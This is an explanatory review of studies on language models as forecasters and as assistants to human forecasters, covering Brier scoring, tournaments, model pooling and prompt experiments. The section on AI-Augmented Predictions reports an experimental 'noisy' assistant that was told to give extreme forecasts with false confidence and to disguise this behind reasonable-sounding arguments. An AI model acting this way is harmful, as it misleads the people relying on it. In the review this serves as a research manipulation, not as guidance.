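# Forecasting Research Institute-linked studies of language models as forecasters and forecasting assistants

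## What is this research, and how are forecasts scored?

Judgemental forecasting means using human reasoning to estimate how likely a future event is, such as a union calling a strike before a certain date or inflation being above 3% next month. Since 2023 a small group of researchers has put the same kind of question to large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and scored the answers against what happened. The group has also tested whether people forecast better when they can consult an LLM. Its best-known members, Philip Tetlock, Ezra Karger and Philipp Schoenegger, work or have worked at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI).

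### The institute and its circle

The Forecasting Research Institute announced its launch in December 2022. Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, is its chief scientist, and Karger, who also works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, was one of the six people on its first core team. The founders saw earlier forecasting research, much of it Tetlock's, as a proof of concept under clean experimental conditions. They wanted to fill its gaps, such as how to forecast very unlikely events or outcomes decades away, and to make forecasts useful to decision-makers. The announcement came two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and none of the projects it listed treated language models as forecasters.

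Two of the works in this field are FRI's own projects. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is a continuously updated test, run by FRI, of AI systems on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) applies the same idea to a computer strategy game, where researchers can get the answers by letting the game run on.

The two best-known papers have a looser connection to FRI. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) pooled the forecasts of twelve language models, and *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) gave people a chat model to consult while they forecast. Neither paper lists FRI as an affiliation. Schoenegger, the lead author of both, appears under the London School of Economics (LSE), Tetlock under the University of Pennsylvania, and Karger, who co-wrote only the second, under the Chicago Fed. However,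 Tetlock and Karger both give FRI as an affiliation in the ForecastBench paper. Schoenegger's LSE staff page, *Dr Philipp Schoenegger*, confirms that he worked at FRI before he joined the school, and The Org's *Philipp Schoenegger* lists him as a research analyst at FRI in 2023.

So "FRI found" is accurate for ForecastBench but not for the two papers, which are university research by people with FRI ties. The studies have overlapping authors and shared methods, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers would be.

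### Tournaments and superforecasters

The methods come from Tetlock's earlier research on people. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) traces that research to the 1980s, when Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going. Tetlock collected checkable economic and political predictions from a widening range of experts and waited to see which came true. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, became famous for finding that the specialists did barely better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

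In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The interviewer in *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* recalls volunteering around 2011, when Tetlock's team was recruiting for a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Some participants forecast much better than the rest, and Tetlock called them superforecasters. The word now means a person with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The record has to be long because somebody will finish near the top of any large contest by luck.

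Researchers associate accuracy with starting from the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. For example, ForecastBench includes questions of the form "Will the number of protests in Niger rise by at least 10% this month?" A forecaster would first count how many past months had such a rise, then consider what is different about this month. People who neglect base rates start from the vivid details of the case and tend to be overconfident.

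Tournaments also showed that the median forecast of everyone who answered a question is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, because people's errors partly cancel. They cancel only to the extent that people err in different directions. This median, called the "human crowd" in these studies, is a hard benchmark for a language model to beat.

### Why the questions concern the future

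An LLM learns from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. When it passes an organic chemistry exam, the examiner cannot easily tell whether it worked out the answers or its training data included the questions and solutions. Schoenegger and Park (2023) argued in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities* that forecasting avoids this problem. The outcome of an event that has not happened yet cannot be in the training data, and the people running the test do not know it either.

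An easier way to test a model is to ask about events that happened after its training data ends. Karger and colleagues distrust this method because developers' stated cutoff dates are estimates, later rounds of training may add newer facts, and each new model makes the old question set obsolete. Letting the model search for news can also expose the answers. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* raises this concern about one earlier system, because Google sometimes misdates pages and an article that appears to predate an event can reveal its result.

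Live questions close off these routes, but they may take months or years to resolve. A model that can see human forecasters' current forecasts can still copy them and score well without any independent analysis, so readers of any such study need to know what information the model had.

### The Brier score

For yes-or-no questions, all these studies use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions.

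| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It also gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. Statisticians call such a scoring rule "strictly proper". Suppose an event has a 70% chance. A forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90% can expect a worse score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as for saying 50%.

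A score of 0.25 is the usual reference point because anyone who answers 50% to every question scores exactly that, whatever happens. A forecaster with a higher average has done worse than someone who always answers 50%. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger read a score as the share of the distance from 0.25 to a perfect 0 that a forecaster has covered, so a score of 0.10 is 60% of the way.

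That bar is low, though. Where it rains one day in five, someone who knows only that fact and forecasts a 20% chance every day will average 0.16. This person is also perfectly calibrated. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and it rains on 20% of the days given a 20% forecast. But the forecast is the same every day, so it is useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. Suppose a second forecaster can identify the two days in five when rain is possible, and it rains on half of them. Saying 50% on those days and 0% on the others is equally well calibrated, but averages 0.10. Both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart improve a Brier score.

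The score also depends on the questions. In the 70% example, a forecaster who knows the true chance can expect no better than 0.21, while almost anyone will score close to 0 on a near-certainty. Harford contrasts the question of whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month with that of whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. Averages from different sets of questions are therefore not directly comparable, and a score of 0.10 in one study may reflect less skill than 0.15 in another.

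Forecasts of a quantity need a different measure, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. One question in Lee and colleagues' game is how many cities a civilisation called Komi will have at turn 240, given that it has 19 at turn 60. A forecaster might answer with five quantiles, putting a 10% chance on 18 or fewer, 25% on 22 or fewer, 50% on 26 or fewer, 75% on 31 or fewer and 90% on 38 or fewer. If Komi ends up with 27 cities, this forecast gets a low (good) CRPS, while the same spread centred on 45, or a much wider spread centred on 26, gets a higher one.

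### GPT-4 enters a tournament, 2023

In the first of these studies, Schoenegger and Park compared a single model's forecasts with those of a human crowd. They entered GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, in the Quarterly Cup on Metaculus, a website that hosts public forecasting tournaments. The cup ran from July to early October 2023, with 51 questions and 843 forecasters. The study used only the 23 yes-or-no questions, because GPT-4 could answer those without a person having to turn its output into a distribution. These included whether the United Auto Workers would strike against a Detroit carmaker, whether the Black Sea grain deal would revive and whether India's Chandrayaan-3 mission would land a rover on the moon.

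Schoenegger and Park gave GPT-4 each question in a separate chat. The prompt told it to act as a superforecaster with a strong record, to consider reasons for and against, and to take account of base rates and similar past events. They then pasted in the background text, the exact rules for settling the question and the question itself, all from Metaculus. This partly made up for GPT-4's lack of recent information, since its training data ended well before the tournament while the human contestants could read the news. GPT-4 made only one forecast per question, so to keep the comparison fair, they compared it with the crowd's median at the end of the same day, when typically 37 people had forecast.

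GPT-4's average Brier score was 0.20, and the crowd's was 0.07. On the scale Bastani and colleagues use, where forecasting 50% on every question earns 0% and perfect forecasts earn 100%, GPT-4 scored 20% and the crowd 72%. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about three times in a thousand (p = 0.003). The crowd's forecast was closer to the outcome than GPT-4's on 18 of the 23 questions. Of all 23, the crowd was on the right side of 50% on 22 and GPT-4 on 16.

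GPT-4's average score was better than that of a constant 50% forecast (0.20 versus 0.25), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Schoenegger and Park overstate this result when they write in their discussion that GPT-4 "did not even outperform" that baseline. With only 23 questions and such varied scores, GPT-4's long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.28, so the data are consistent with a useless forecaster or a mediocre one with some skill. Two of the questions concerned who would be leading Gabon on the same day, so there were effectively fewer than 23 independent questions. The evidence that GPT-4 did worse than the crowd is much stronger.

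Schoenegger and Park considered whether GPT-4 did poorly because human feedback during training had taught it to hedge towards 50%, which would keep its scores near 0.25. Its forecasts clustered somewhat more tightly than the crowd's, but the difference was not significant, and a sample this small could easily miss a real tendency. On some questions, the prompt included the crowd's current median, which GPT-4 could have copied, but its accuracy on those questions did not differ significantly from its accuracy on the rest (p = 0.085).

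The result is now out of date. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (FRI, July 2026) ranked several AI systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that on Metaculus itself, a team of ten professional forecasters no longer had a significant lead over a team of the ten best bots.

The 2023 study compared one answer from one model with the median forecast of several dozen people, so part of the crowd's lead may have come from pooling rather than better judgement. Schoenegger and Park considered this and replied that GPT-4 might already contain a crowd of sorts, because it had learned from text by many people. This defence is weak, because a single answer still includes any error from that run of the model, with no other answers to offset it. They also proposed using a crowd of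 models, and within five months Schoenegger, Park, Tetlock and Indre Tuminauskaite had tried this with twelve models.

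## Can a crowd of language models match a human crowd?

The case for asking twelve models instead of one rests on arithmetic that holds for any group of forecasters. Suppose three models give an event a 30%, 60% and 80% chance, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.49, 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.23. The mean of the three forecasts is about 57%, and a forecast of 57% scores 0.188. The improvement of 0.042 is exactly the variance of the forecasts, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) give the general rule, which dates from 1994, in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*:

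Brier score of the average forecast = average Brier score of the forecasts − variance of the forecasts

Variance is never negative, so the average forecast scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average. It can still score worse than the best forecaster, as in the example, where the model that said 80% scored 0.04, far better than the pool.

Pooling does not remove errors that all the forecasters share. If each model's forecast had been 20 points lower, at 10%, 40% and 60%, the variance would still be 0.042, but the pooled forecast would score 0.40. Douven (2026) also warns in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that the rule does not prove that adding variety makes a crowd more accurate. A new model that disagrees with the others raises the variance, but it may raise the average score by more, which would make the pooled forecast worse.

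*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* pooled forecasts by their median, so the rule does not apply exactly. A median protects against one absurd answer, but it can score worse than the models do on average. If three models forecast 10%, 90% and 90% and the event does not happen, the median scores 0.81, while the models' average score is 0.54.

### Twelve models and 925 people

In the first of the paper's two studies, Schoenegger, Tetlock and their co-authors took 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. The questions included whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000 by the new year, whether Hamas would lose control of Gaza and whether a nearly continuous human chain would stretch along a Scottish canal.

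The twelve models came from companies in six countries and ranged from small open models to GPT-4. Some were closely related. GPT-4 was included both with and without web search, Google's PaLM 2 was included both directly and through the Bard chatbot, and Solar was a variation on Meta's Llama 2. The team asked every model each question three times, within 48 hours of the question opening, using a prompt much like the one from the 2023 study. They collected 1,007 of a possible 1,116 forecasts. Most of the missing forecasts were due to technical faults or models that refused to answer sensitive questions.

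The team recorded the human crowd's median at the end of the day the models answered, or at the end of the second day if they answered on the first. The figure of 925 people is the number who made at least one forecast during the tournament, not the number who contributed to each median.

The LLM crowd's average Brier score of 0.20 was not significantly different from the human crowd's 0.19 (p = 0.850). The LLM crowd also did significantly better than a constant 50% forecast, which scores 0.25 (p = 0.026). GPT-4 alone had not significantly beaten that baseline in 2023.

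### How strong is the evidence for a tie?

With only 31 questions, the failure to find a difference between the LLM crowd and the human crowd is weak evidence that the models "rival human crowd accuracy", as the paper's subtitle says. The published averages and standard deviations are consistent with the LLM crowd being anywhere from about 0.07 better to 0.09 worse than the human crowd.

The choice of test added to the uncertainty. The reported test has 60 degrees of freedom, which is right for two separate samples of 31 questions, but both crowds answered the same 31. A paired test, with 30 degrees of freedom, would have compared the two scores on each question. This removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others, so a paired test can usually detect smaller gaps.

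The team also ran an equivalence test, which they had not preregistered, to check whether the data ruled out a gap larger than 0.081 Brier points. The result was significant, but the team acknowledges in the *Science Advances* version of the paper that these bounds are wide. They are wider than the 0.06-point gap between the human crowd's score and 0.25, the score for forecasting 50% every time, so a forecaster who always said 50% could also count as equivalent to the human crowd.

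The human crowd was also an undemanding benchmark here. Its scores varied so much between questions that its lead over a constant 50% forecast is not statistically significant on the published figures (p is about 0.09). This may be partly because the team took the human medians soon after each question opened. On 15 of the 31 questions, the forecasters could not yet see what the rest of the crowd thought. Douven adds that a tournament median of this kind is easier to match than a prediction market, where traders bet repeatedly and react to one another.

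In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, Nikos, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2024) argued that this paper and others had misled the public by communicating their results carelessly. They work for FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, and acknowledge that much of its work would be obsolete if simple systems could forecast this well. Their criticism is fair when applied to the word "rival". Two of them had already helped Schoenegger's team find and correct a coding error in the equivalence test.

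### Did pooling help?

GPT-4 scored 0.15 without web search, better than both crowds, and 0.16 with it. Bard scored 0.19, and the other nine models scored between 0.21 and 0.38. In the preprint, the team took the fact that only three models beat the median as a sign of crowd wisdom. In the journal version, they say more cautiously that they could not show that the pool outperformed the individual models.

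The twelve individual scores average 0.23, about 0.03 worse than the pool's score. About half of that gap is due to one model, Cohere's Coral, which scored 0.38, while the other eleven average 0.21.

This does not prove that GPT-4 was better than the pool. Picking the best of twelve models afterwards favours whichever was lucky, and only comparisons involving Coral showed significant differences between forecasters. But GPT-4 was the model most people would have picked in advance, and someone who used it alone would have done at least as well on these questions while querying one model instead of twelve.

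### The lean towards yes

The models' average forecast was 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. The team compared this with acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. If most models lean the same way, pooling their forecasts will preserve the error.

The evidence for the lean is weaker than it looks. The paper reports a test statistic of 86 for the difference between the average forecast and 50%, but its published figures give about 11. Even the lower figure treats the 1,007 forecasts as independent, although they concern only 31 events. If four more of those events had happened, the average forecast would have been almost exactly right.

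The models also favoured round numbers, as people do. They forecast 50% 38 times and never forecast 49% or 51%. Most were poorly calibrated. Falcon was the best calibrated but was less accurate than GPT-4 (0.21 against 0.15, where lower is better).

### Showing the models the human forecast

The second study used the same questions but only two models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, neither with web access. Each model first gave a range of probabilities, and the team used the midpoint as the model's forecast. They then told the model the human crowd's median and invited it to revise. In the prompt, they also told it that single forecasters rarely beat a crowd, but that crowds are sometimes wrong.

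Both models' forecasts improved significantly after they saw the human median. The models also narrowed their ranges when the median fell inside them, and made larger revisions when their first forecasts were further from it. But averaging each model's first forecast with the human median produced better scores than the revised forecasts did.

| Model | First forecast | After seeing the human median | Average of first forecast and human median |
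|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The averaging rule explains why averaging a model's forecast with the human median is hard to beat. For two forecasts, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap between them. Suppose a model forecasts 80%, the human median is 40% and the event does not happen. The two forecasts score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40. The halfway point, 60%, scores 0.36, which is the average score minus the variance of 0.04 (a quarter of 0.4²). A model that moves only a quarter of the way to the human median, to 70%, scores 0.49 because its forecast keeps most of its original error and uses little of the crowd's information.

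GPT-4 and Claude 2 probably made this mistake. The journal version also reports a score of 0.12 in an ambiguous sentence, most likely for the human median alone. If that reading is right, a model could have done best by copying the crowd's forecast. It would also mean that, if the models moved a fixed share of the way towards the crowd, they moved less than half.

The models moved towards a more accurate number after reading a prompt that recommended it, so the improvement does not show that they used the new evidence well. The scores are also not comparable with those from the first study, because the team took these human medians later, when the crowd knew more.

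### Can better prompts do the same job?

Like pooling, rewording the question is an inexpensive way to get more from existing models. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), again including Tetlock, tested rewording in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They gave 100 ForecastBench questions to four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. All the questions resolved in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended.

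The control prompt asked only for a probability. Each of 37 other prompts added one idea, such as asking the model to reason step by step, asking it to imagine a debate or offering it a tip. The team measured how much each addition changed a model's Brier score on the same question. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23.

Most of the additions made almost no difference. Asking the model in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur helped most, lowering the score by 0.014. Asking for the historical base rate first lowered it by 0.011. Neither effect was significant in the main analysis, which accounted for the repeated use of the same questions and models. A simpler analysis that ignored this repetition found significant benefits from both prompts and from one that asked the model to step back from the question.

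Two prompts clearly made forecasts worse. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning, which means updating a starting probability with each piece of evidence, raised the score by 0.030. A prompt called "propose-evaluate-select" raised it by 0.033. Both pushed forecasts further from 50% than the control did, but that alone doesn't explain the harm, because step-by-step reasoning pushed forecasts almost as far without making them worse.

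In a second experiment, the team added two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, and tried 18 longer prompts. Some combined the better ideas from the first round, and others came from earlier papers or the AI companies' prompt-writing tools. The only prompt with a significant effect made forecasts worse, raising the score by 0.023. Superforecasters had written it for ForecastBench. Its instructions are to state odds, think of two or three related events, give new odds supposing each of them happens, and then settle on a final answer. A long "you are a superforecaster" prompt, like those in the earlier studies, changed the score by 0.002.

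A method that works for skilled people may therefore fail when written into a prompt. This result is limited because the models could not look anything up, and some questions were about whether a temperature or an interest rate would be higher a week later, which prompt wording could do little to help predict. In the first experiment, the average forecast was below 50% under every prompt, so the tendency to forecast above 50% in the 2024 study is not a fixed trait of language models.

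### Which models to pool, and how

By 2026, researchers were asking which models to combine and how much weight to give each. Aitchison and colleagues, at the company Mantic, had five models forecast 113 Metaculus questions. They then tested all 101 permitted teams of five forecasts, in which a model could supply more than one. The best team used two forecasts from a model that Mantic had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

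Grok 4 was only third in accuracy, but removing it lowered the team's score the most, by 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect forecasts earn 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other. Mantic chose the best team using the same questions it scored the team on, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the pattern is what one would expect from the averaging rule.

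Asking one model the same question repeatedly adds less variety than asking different models. *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches by having models estimate weights and prices from photographs. Pooling one answer from each of three models worked best, while collecting repeated, more random answers from a single model raised the cost without a significant benefit. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that discussion between models likewise improves accuracy in mixed groups but not in groups made up of one model.

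Douven tested whether a pool does better when a program learns each model's weight from past questions. On 94 questions that resolved after all fifteen models' training had ended, the median scored 0.343 and the mean 0.313, both worse than a constant 50%. Learned weights brought the score down to 0.241, barely better than a constant 50%. The program gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the others' than to accurate models. It gave nine of the fifteen a negative weight, so a high forecast from one of those nine lowered the pooled forecast.

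Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results with ForecastBench data in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*. They divided 70 models into 16 overlapping groups and tested whether any two weaker models could together match the best one in their group. With learned weights, at least one pair did so in 11 of the 16 groups. This test is generous, because each group had about 70 pairs on average and the best of them would do well partly by luck. Across all pairs, 28% matched the best model with learned weights and only 6% with a simple average. Combining three models instead of two succeeded in one more group, and adding a fourth or fifth brought no further gain.

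Pooling more models can make forecasts less accurate. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament on the prospects of business ventures in which a pool of all 20 models was less accurate than the best model alone. Metaculus likewise found that pooling 274 forecasting bots gave worse results than pooling the top ten.

*ForecastGym* (2026) tested forecasting agents against market prices. The median of four models scored 0.215 and the best single model 0.217, while the market scored 0.176 (lower is better). An equal blend of the models' average and the market price scored 0.189. A blend with 80% of the weight on the market scored 0.179, still slightly worse than the market price alone.

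## Do people forecast better with a language model to consult?

People who use a chatbot usually ask it questions and read its reasoning before deciding what they think, rather than averaging its forecast with one they have already made. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger and colleagues tested this kind of use in a randomised experiment. On 21 November 2023 they gave six forecasting questions to 1,152 people recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay.

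All six questions asked for a number that would be known by the end of December. They covered the closing value of the Dow Jones Transportation Average, migrant arrivals in Europe across the Mediterranean, the Bitcoin network's hash rate (its total computing power), commercial flights in operation worldwide, new AI papers on a large preprint site, and the price of a dollar in roubles.

Everyone received a link to a chat page that looked like ChatGPT. Two groups got GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. It had no web access. For one group, the team instructed the model to act as a superforecaster, start from base rates and give a range of uncertainty. For the other, the team instructed it to ignore base rates, take an extreme position, express no doubt and hide this behind reasonable-sounding arguments. The paper calls this assistant "noisy". The control group got DaVinci-003,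 an older and weaker OpenAI model, with instructions not to forecast at all.

Participants had to send their assistant at least one message but could otherwise use it as much as they liked. The team excluded 161 people who failed an attention check or never used the assistant, which left 991.

### Errors on a common scale

Errors in roubles and errors in flights can't be averaged directly, so the team divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on the same question. For example, if the Dow Jones Transportation Average closes at 16,000 and the control group's errors have a standard deviation of 2,000 points, a forecast of 15,000 is off by 1,000 and scores 0.5. Lower scores are better, and a participant's overall score is the average across the six questions. To limit the effect of absurd answers, the team also replaced the most extreme 5% of errors at each end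 with less extreme values before dividing, and capped extreme scores afterwards.

The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.64 with the noisy one. The improvements of 24% and 28% over the control group are both statistically significant, but the difference between the two assistants is not (p = 0.391). The journal version (Schoenegger et al., 2025) gives the same percentages.

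The question about Bitcoin's hash rate strongly affected these results. The true figure was in the hundreds of millions, but many participants gave far smaller numbers, perhaps because they confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price in dollars. The noisy group's median answer was five orders of magnitude higher than the other groups' and much closer to the truth.

Without this question, the average errors are 0.67 for the control group, 0.40 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.47 with the noisy one. The improvements over the control group become 41% and 29%, and the superforecasting assistant is significantly better than the noisy one (p = 0.024). However, the team chose to drop the question after seeing the data, and dropping it produced the ranking they had predicted. With the question included, each assistant's users had the lower error on three of the six questions.

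### Why did a bad assistant help?

The team also had each assistant forecast alone, given only the question text. The superforecasting assistant's own forecasts were closer to the truth on all six questions, but its users did not always do better.

| Question | Superforecasting assistant's own forecast | Its users' error | Noisy assistant's own forecast | Its users' error | Control group's error |
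|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation index | 6% too low | 0.66 | 13% too high | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Migrant arrivals | 20% too high | 0.34 | 471% too high | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 49% too low | 2.10 | 57% too high | 1.47 | 1.99 |
| Commercial flights | 4% too low | 0.15 | 46% too high | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| AI papers | 55% too low | 0.30 | 322% too high | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Roubles per dollar | 15% too low | 0.54 | 70% too high | 0.78 | 0.67 |

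On the question about commercial flights, the noisy assistant's forecast was 46% too high and the other assistant's was only 4% too low, yet the noisy assistant's users had one-fifth the error of the other assistant's users. Better advice therefore cannot fully explain the gains in accuracy.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made people think harder. Another possibility is anchoring, where people stay close to the number the assistant offers. Few people know how many commercial flights operate in a day, so someone with no idea may do this. Even a forecast 46% too high is much better than a guess ten times too high.

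The scoring could also make a bad assistant look useful. If a few enormous errors dominate a group's average error, an assistant can lower that average by preventing them, even if it doesn't improve ordinary forecasts. The paper's appendix supports this explanation, since most of the noisy group's advantage came from having fewer errors at the cap.

The flight figures are also consistent with this. If every user of the noisy assistant had copied its forecast, an average error of 0.03 would mean that one unit on the scale was about 15 times the true number of flights (0.46 ÷ 0.03). On that scale, a forecast that is off by 46% scores only 0.03, while a guess ten times too high scores about 0.6.

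The groups rank differently by median error, which a few wild answers barely affect. Leaving out the hash rate question, the median error per question averaged 0.11 with the superforecasting assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the noisy assistant. The noisy assistant apparently prevented some huge errors but made more typical forecasts worse. Anchoring would explain both effects. Extra thought could explain why there were fewer huge errors, but it is hard to see why it would make typical forecasts worse.

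The experiment still cannot rule out that extra thought helped, because both GPT-4-Turbo groups received numbers and conversation together. Separating their effects would require a group that saw only a number, or one that talked to GPT-4-Turbo without getting a number.

### Skill, difficulty and the crowd

Earlier studies of consultants, call-centre staff and other workers had found that AI helped the weakest performers most. To test whether the same was true of forecasting, the team gave participants three probability questions, such as whether US petrol would exceed $4 a gallon, and asked them to guess other people's average answers. The team classed the half who did better as higher-skilled. The assistants' effects on the two halves differed by only 0.004 for the superforecasting version (p = 0.951) and 0.001 for the noisy one (p = 0.985).

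This is weak evidence that skill makes no difference. The short test was a poor measure of skill, since the "higher-skilled" half of the control group did not do significantly better on the main questions than the other half (a gap of 0.06, p = 0.232). The margin of error is also about 0.12 either way, more than half the superforecasting assistant's average benefit of 0.21.

The test of whether the assistants' effects depended on question difficulty has a similar problem. A sample of control participants rated migrant arrivals and the hash rate as the hardest questions. The superforecasting assistant reduced errors by 0.11 less on these two questions than on the other four, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.067). The noisy assistant's effect did not differ significantly either. With the hash rate excluded, the noisy assistant helped significantly less on migrant arrivals, the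 only hard question left, than on the other four (p = 0.004).

Schoenegger and colleagues also worried that if many people consult the same model, their errors will become more alike and cancel out less when their forecasts are pooled. Using the median forecasts for all six questions, they found an error of 0.55 in the control group, 0.52 in the group with the superforecasting assistant and 0.41 in the group with the noisy one. When one question is dropped, the noisy assistant's group goes from the lowest error to the highest. They concluded only that the assistants did not consistently reduce the crowd's accuracy.

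Even that may be too strong, because the paper introduces the measure as one of median forecasts but then describes taking the median of the outcome variable, which is the error. The median error can differ greatly from the error of the median forecast. If three people forecast 50, 100 and 210 and the truth is 110, their median error is 60, but their median forecast is off by only 10. If the team used median errors, they measured how well a typical participant did, not how well the crowd did.

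In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 Metaculus questions had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro takes to mean that consulting a second model adds little. But this measure exaggerates how alike the models are. A forecaster who always says 40% and one who always says 60% have perfectly correlated errors, because each forecaster's error changes only with the outcome.

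Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts did not move detectably further towards the models' forecasts than their shared movement towards the truth would explain. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Its later forecasts also dated from as early as February 2023, when few forecasters can have been relying on chatbots.

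### The missing group without AI

Every participant in *AI-Augmented Predictions* had a language model, so the experiment does not show that people forecast better with AI than without it. The team chose this design so that all three groups would put similar effort into the task. They thought the control group's model, DaVinci-003, would help little more than no assistant, and that AI was unlikely to make forecasts worse overall, but they had no data on either point. The control model was also weaker than the others and barred from forecasting, so the study cannot show which difference mattered.

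*Programming Prescience* (Dhawka, Wilson and Head, 2026), an interview study of people who build forecasting bots, describes the experiment without this detail, as showing that people did better with an AI than alone.

With 991 participants, the small p-values are strong evidence that similar people answering these six questions would probably benefit. They are much weaker evidence about other questions, because there were only six and a single one could reverse the ranking of the assistants. The participants were recruited online, and nothing identified any of them as skilled forecasters.

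The headline result also depends on a change to the preregistered analysis. The team had planned to cap the most extreme 5% of errors only in the control group, but did so in all three groups because outliers had made the groups' results differ by up to a factor of a thousand on some questions. The change was sensible, but it matters because much of the noisy assistant's advantage came from extreme errors.

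### Does the pair beat the model alone?

*AI-Augmented Predictions* did not test this, but Ming (2026) did, using newer models, in a pilot study titled *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*. Ming put 78 students and other adults in Berkeley into teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and 14 each had access to one of four models, ranging from a small version of Llama to Gemini 3 Pro. Each team discussed ten live questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and each member entered a separate forecast. The models also forecast alone.

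| Forecasters | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone, average of four | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with a model averaged about 0.136, slightly better than people without AI but far worse than the models alone. Only the nine people who reasoned back and forth with it, whom Ming calls "Cyborgs", did better than the models. Ming says they matched or exceeded the market, but their score of 0.038 is slightly worse than the market's 0.035.

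Ming sorted people into these styles afterwards, based on how they had worked, so the Cyborgs may have been better forecasters to begin with. They scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to see other people's perspectives, and somewhat higher on reasoning tests.

Some of the numbers are also odd. Ming excluded one participant with a Brier score of −0.005, which is impossible because an average of squares can't be negative. The standard deviation among the 35 people without AI must have been about 0.01, which is surprisingly small given that answering 70% instead of 30% on one of ten questions changes a person's average by 0.04. The pilot does little more than justify a larger trial, which Ming is preparing.

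Another 30 people used a small model that asked questions but withheld answers. Ming judged that some of them would have copied the model if it had given answers. This group scored 0.149, about the same as people without AI, while the copiers in the main study scored 0.104. This suggests that the copiers benefited from the model's number rather than the conversation, as we would expect if the anchoring explanation for the noisy assistant is right.

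Combining separate forecasts statistically has worked better than this, though the gains are small. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, studied 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a human crowd or a statistical model. They started from the formula

combined forecast = existing forecast + λ × (model's forecast − existing forecast)

If a market's forecast is 70%, a model's is 55% and the model's weight, λ, is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%. The best λ is positive when moving the existing forecast slightly towards the model's tends to make it more accurate, for example when existing forecasts are usually too high on the questions where the model's forecast is lower. A model can therefore improve a forecast that is more accurate than its own.

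The best of the four models scored 0.095, while the existing forecasts, corrected for calibration, scored 0.076. A weighted combination of model and existing forecasts scored 0.073, an improvement of 3.35% over the existing forecasts alone. The models received much less weight where many people had already traded or forecast, and the gain on Polymarket was too small to distinguish from zero. On 1,173 later questions, the overall gain was similar in size but no longer statistically significant.

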